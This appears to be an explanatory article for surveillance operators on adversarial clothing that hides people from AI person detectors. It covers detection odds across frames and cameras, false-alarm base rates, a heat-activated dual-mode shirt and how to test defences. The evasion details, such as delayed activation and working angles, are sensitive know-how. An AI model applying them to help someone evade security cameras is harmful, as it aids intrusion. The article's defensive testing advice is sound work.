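The filmed results in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* suggest that q can be very high. The outfit succeeded in 86.2% of frames and hid the wearer throughout 39.6% of clips lasting about three seconds. At 25 frames per second, each clip has about 75 frames, so if errors were independent between frames, the outfit would have hidden the wearer throughout only about one clip in 70,000. To match the measured 39.6%, q would have to be about 99%. This estimate is rough because the model treats all clips alike, whereas some camera positions were probably much harder for the outfit. It still shows that a tester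 has to measure the risk for a whole walk and cannot calculate it from the ASR per frame.

A second camera gives a more independent chance of detection than the next frame from the same camera, because it films the person from a different angle and in different light. If an outfit had a 39.6% chance of getting past each camera and the cameras were independent, it would get past all of them about 6% of the time with three cameras and about 1% with five. Identical cameras mounted at the same height and running the same detector would share more of their errors, so the wearer's chances would be better than these figures.

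The operator can lose this advantage if the software requires several detections in a row before it reports a person, as some systems might to suppress false alarms. With 20 independent frames and an ASR of 80%, the chance of five consecutive detections is only about 0.4%. Correlation between frames raises that chance, because detections tend to come in runs, but a strict rule still favours the wearer. A better rule would start a tentative track after one confident detection and then examine that part of the scene more closely.

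The cars that Wang and colleagues tested do something similar. After detecting a sign, they store its position until they have driven past, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking software typically stores an object for less than three seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, some attacks that had succeeded roughly 50% to 90% of the time on earlier measures succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even though the attacker knew the model. A CCTV system can't rely on a stored position because people move, so it has to keep following the person by other means, such as motion.

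Searching recorded footage gives the operator further advantages. Bitdefender explains that Swearingen's patterns don't stop the camera from recording the scene, and a person watching the video can still see the car. Only the automatic identification, logging and alerts fail. Investigators can run the recording through several detectors, lower the threshold, or use defences that are too slow for live video. They can also wait for better software, while the wearer cannot change the pattern that was recorded.

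Once investigators find the person in a single frame, they can search the other cameras for a green and pink shirt, by eye or with software that matches clothing. This makes the person easier to trace than a plain grey jacket would.

This may not matter to someone who only wants to stay out of routine logs, because nobody is likely to search the footage for them. But they need the pattern to work nearly everywhere. If a wrap had hidden the Norfolk driver's car four times out of five, the cameras would still have recorded it about 105 times.

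### An intruder, an alarm and a guard

An intruder has few chances to retry and may face a guard who notices a strange outfit at once. But the guard may be responsible for dozens of screens and depend on the detector to point out the one that matters. If the detector misses the intruder, the guard may never look at the right screen.

Several defences can raise an alarm when they find a suspected patch. Suppose such an alarm is wrong for 0.5% of ordinary people, and 10,000 people pass the camera each day:

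0.005 × 10,000 = 50 false alarms a day

Fifty false alarms a day is about one every half hour. If each takes two minutes to check, the guard spends 100 minutes a day on them. Suppose one passer-by a day wears an adversarial pattern, and the alarm detects 90% of such people. Only about one alarm in 57 would then be real, and a guard who has just dismissed 50 false ones may well dismiss the real one too.

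The same alarm would be useful at a warehouse where 20 people pass each night, because it would give one false alarm every ten nights on average. An operator can therefore judge a false-positive rate only after multiplying it by the number of people in view.

The false-alarm rate must also be measured per person. Many papers report errors per image, and a camera may take 100 images of each passer-by. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.5% per image would lead to at least one false alarm for 39% of people. Correlation between errors would lower that figure, since a harmless floral shirt tends to cause the same error repeatedly, but it would still be above 0.5%.

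To keep false alarms to one a day among 10,000 people, the operator needs a rate of 0.01% per person, which is fairly easy to test. If a system raises no false alarm in a sample of n people, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The operator would therefore need about 30,000 ordinary passers-by with no false alarm, or three days' worth of footage. The sample should include summer and winter clothing, sports shirts and local fashions, because a plain winter coat is unlikely to set off the alarm.

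Much of the harm from false alarms falls on passers-by. Jalopnik mentions a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives, and a motoring journalist whom police detained after one such error. An operator who sends a guard to question everyone in a busily patterned shirt would create a similar problem. It would be safer for a patch alarm to trigger a second check, for example by a slower detector, before anyone approaches the person.

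### Adding a second sensor

Most printed patterns affect only visible light, so a thermal camera may still detect the wearer, because it records heat and a person is usually warmer than the background. However, two recent designs attack both visible-light and thermal images.

For *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), Long, Jiang and colleagues made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches it on. Thin heating pads warm the fabric, and at about 30 °C a layer of black dye becomes transparent and reveals a coloured pattern. The researchers also optimised the pads' shapes against thermal detectors, so the heat forms a second pattern. The change takes 50 seconds. The wearer can walk past a guard in a black shirt and activate it later, which removes much of the risk of being noticed.

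Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surroundings, including a lift, a shopping mall and a street. In their digital tests, the shirt's visible-light pattern hid people from YOLOv3 in 54.4% of cases on the Inria photographs, while the thermal pattern succeeded in 85.4% of cases on another dataset. Suppose both rates applied to the same scene and the misses were independent. A system that sounded an alarm whenever either camera found a person would then miss the wearer in about 46% of frames. The thermal camera would help, but much less than it would against an ordinary printed shirt.

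The shirt needs a power bank and a temperature controller, and its dye might turn transparent by itself on a very hot day. In example frames, it worked at up to 30 metres in visible light and at viewing angles of up to 35°. The distance is hard to compare with other studies, because a zoom lens can make a distant person look large. The angle is more useful to a defender, because two cameras that view the same spot at right angles can't both be within 35° of a pattern on the chest. At least one should therefore see the wearer from outside the range of angles at which the shirt worked. Against this design, a second viewpoint may help as much as a second kind of sensor.

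That advantage could disappear with full outfits. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues presented clothing for all viewing angles in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026. They placed the materials that affect visible light beside those that affect heat, because overlapping layers reduce the light from the pattern. They attacked detectors that combine visible and thermal images in different ways. They report high success rates in simulation and physical tests, and a method that improves transfer to combined detectors the attacker has not seen.

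A thermal camera therefore forces the attacker to use a more elaborate garment, and an operator should test the combined system against clothing made for both channels. A light beam across a doorway or a contact on a window forms no image, so it reacts the same way whatever a person is wearing. But many sites adopted person detectors because simpler sensors also react to foxes and moving branches. At an empty site at night, an operator could still send the guard a picture of any large moving object that the detector fails to identify.

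### What a test has to include

A defence should be tested against the largest pattern an attacker could wear. Good results against a small square on the chest, or a certificate for a small patch, do not show that it would work against a full outfit.

The viewing angle also depends on the camera's height. In the sequence-level study's simulated tests, the older AdvTexture pattern succeeded in 67.1% of frames at a camera elevation of 40° and in 91.7% at 70°. A result from a camera on a tripod in a corridor may therefore not hold for one mounted near the ceiling.

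Simulation is the easiest way to test many conditions. *PADetBench* (2024) uses simulators to run 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors under exactly matched conditions, which filming cannot provide. Filmed tests are still necessary, because the same clothes often give different results in simulation and on film. These tests should cover more variety than most researchers have included. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports on a review that found researchers had rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or the way they wore the clothes. The reviewers recommended including different body shapes and people who use mobility aids.

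The test should use the operator's own threshold and tracking software, and measure the share of walks in which the system never reports the wearer. The 3/n rule applies here too. If the system finds the wearer in all of 30 independent walks, the true rate of complete evasion is probably below 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 independent walks without a miss. Two volunteers who each walk 150 times would not be enough, because their walks are too similar to count as independent.

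For a shop that counts customers, a test with ready-made adversarial shirts may be enough, because a few missed people hardly change the total. A site with an intruder alarm needs to be tested with adaptive attacks on the complete system, with every component that runs at night switched on.

### NIST and the EU AI Act

NIST, the US standards institute, has run independent tests of this kind for face-analysis software. It evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine kinds of physical attack, in which people tried to look like someone else or to avoid looking like themselves. Some people wore elaborate masks, and others wore only an N95 mask. A similar comparison using patterned clothing would help buyers of person detectors.

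NIST also published an edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It classifies attacks by when they occur in the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A worn pattern is an evasion attack, meaning it acts on a trained model through its input. The taxonomy gives operators and suppliers a common vocabulary and discusses the limits of known defences. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for a defence to meet.

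Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify an attack success rate, pattern size or test method. Certain police uses and systems that identify people remotely from biometric data can count as high-risk, but a shop's people-counter that identifies nobody probably does not.

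Long and colleagues note that a separate part of the Act restricts real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for serious crime and terrorism. That rule directly addresses some of the wearers' concerns, but it does not prohibit cameras that detect people without identifying them.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 15 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers and operators can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text.
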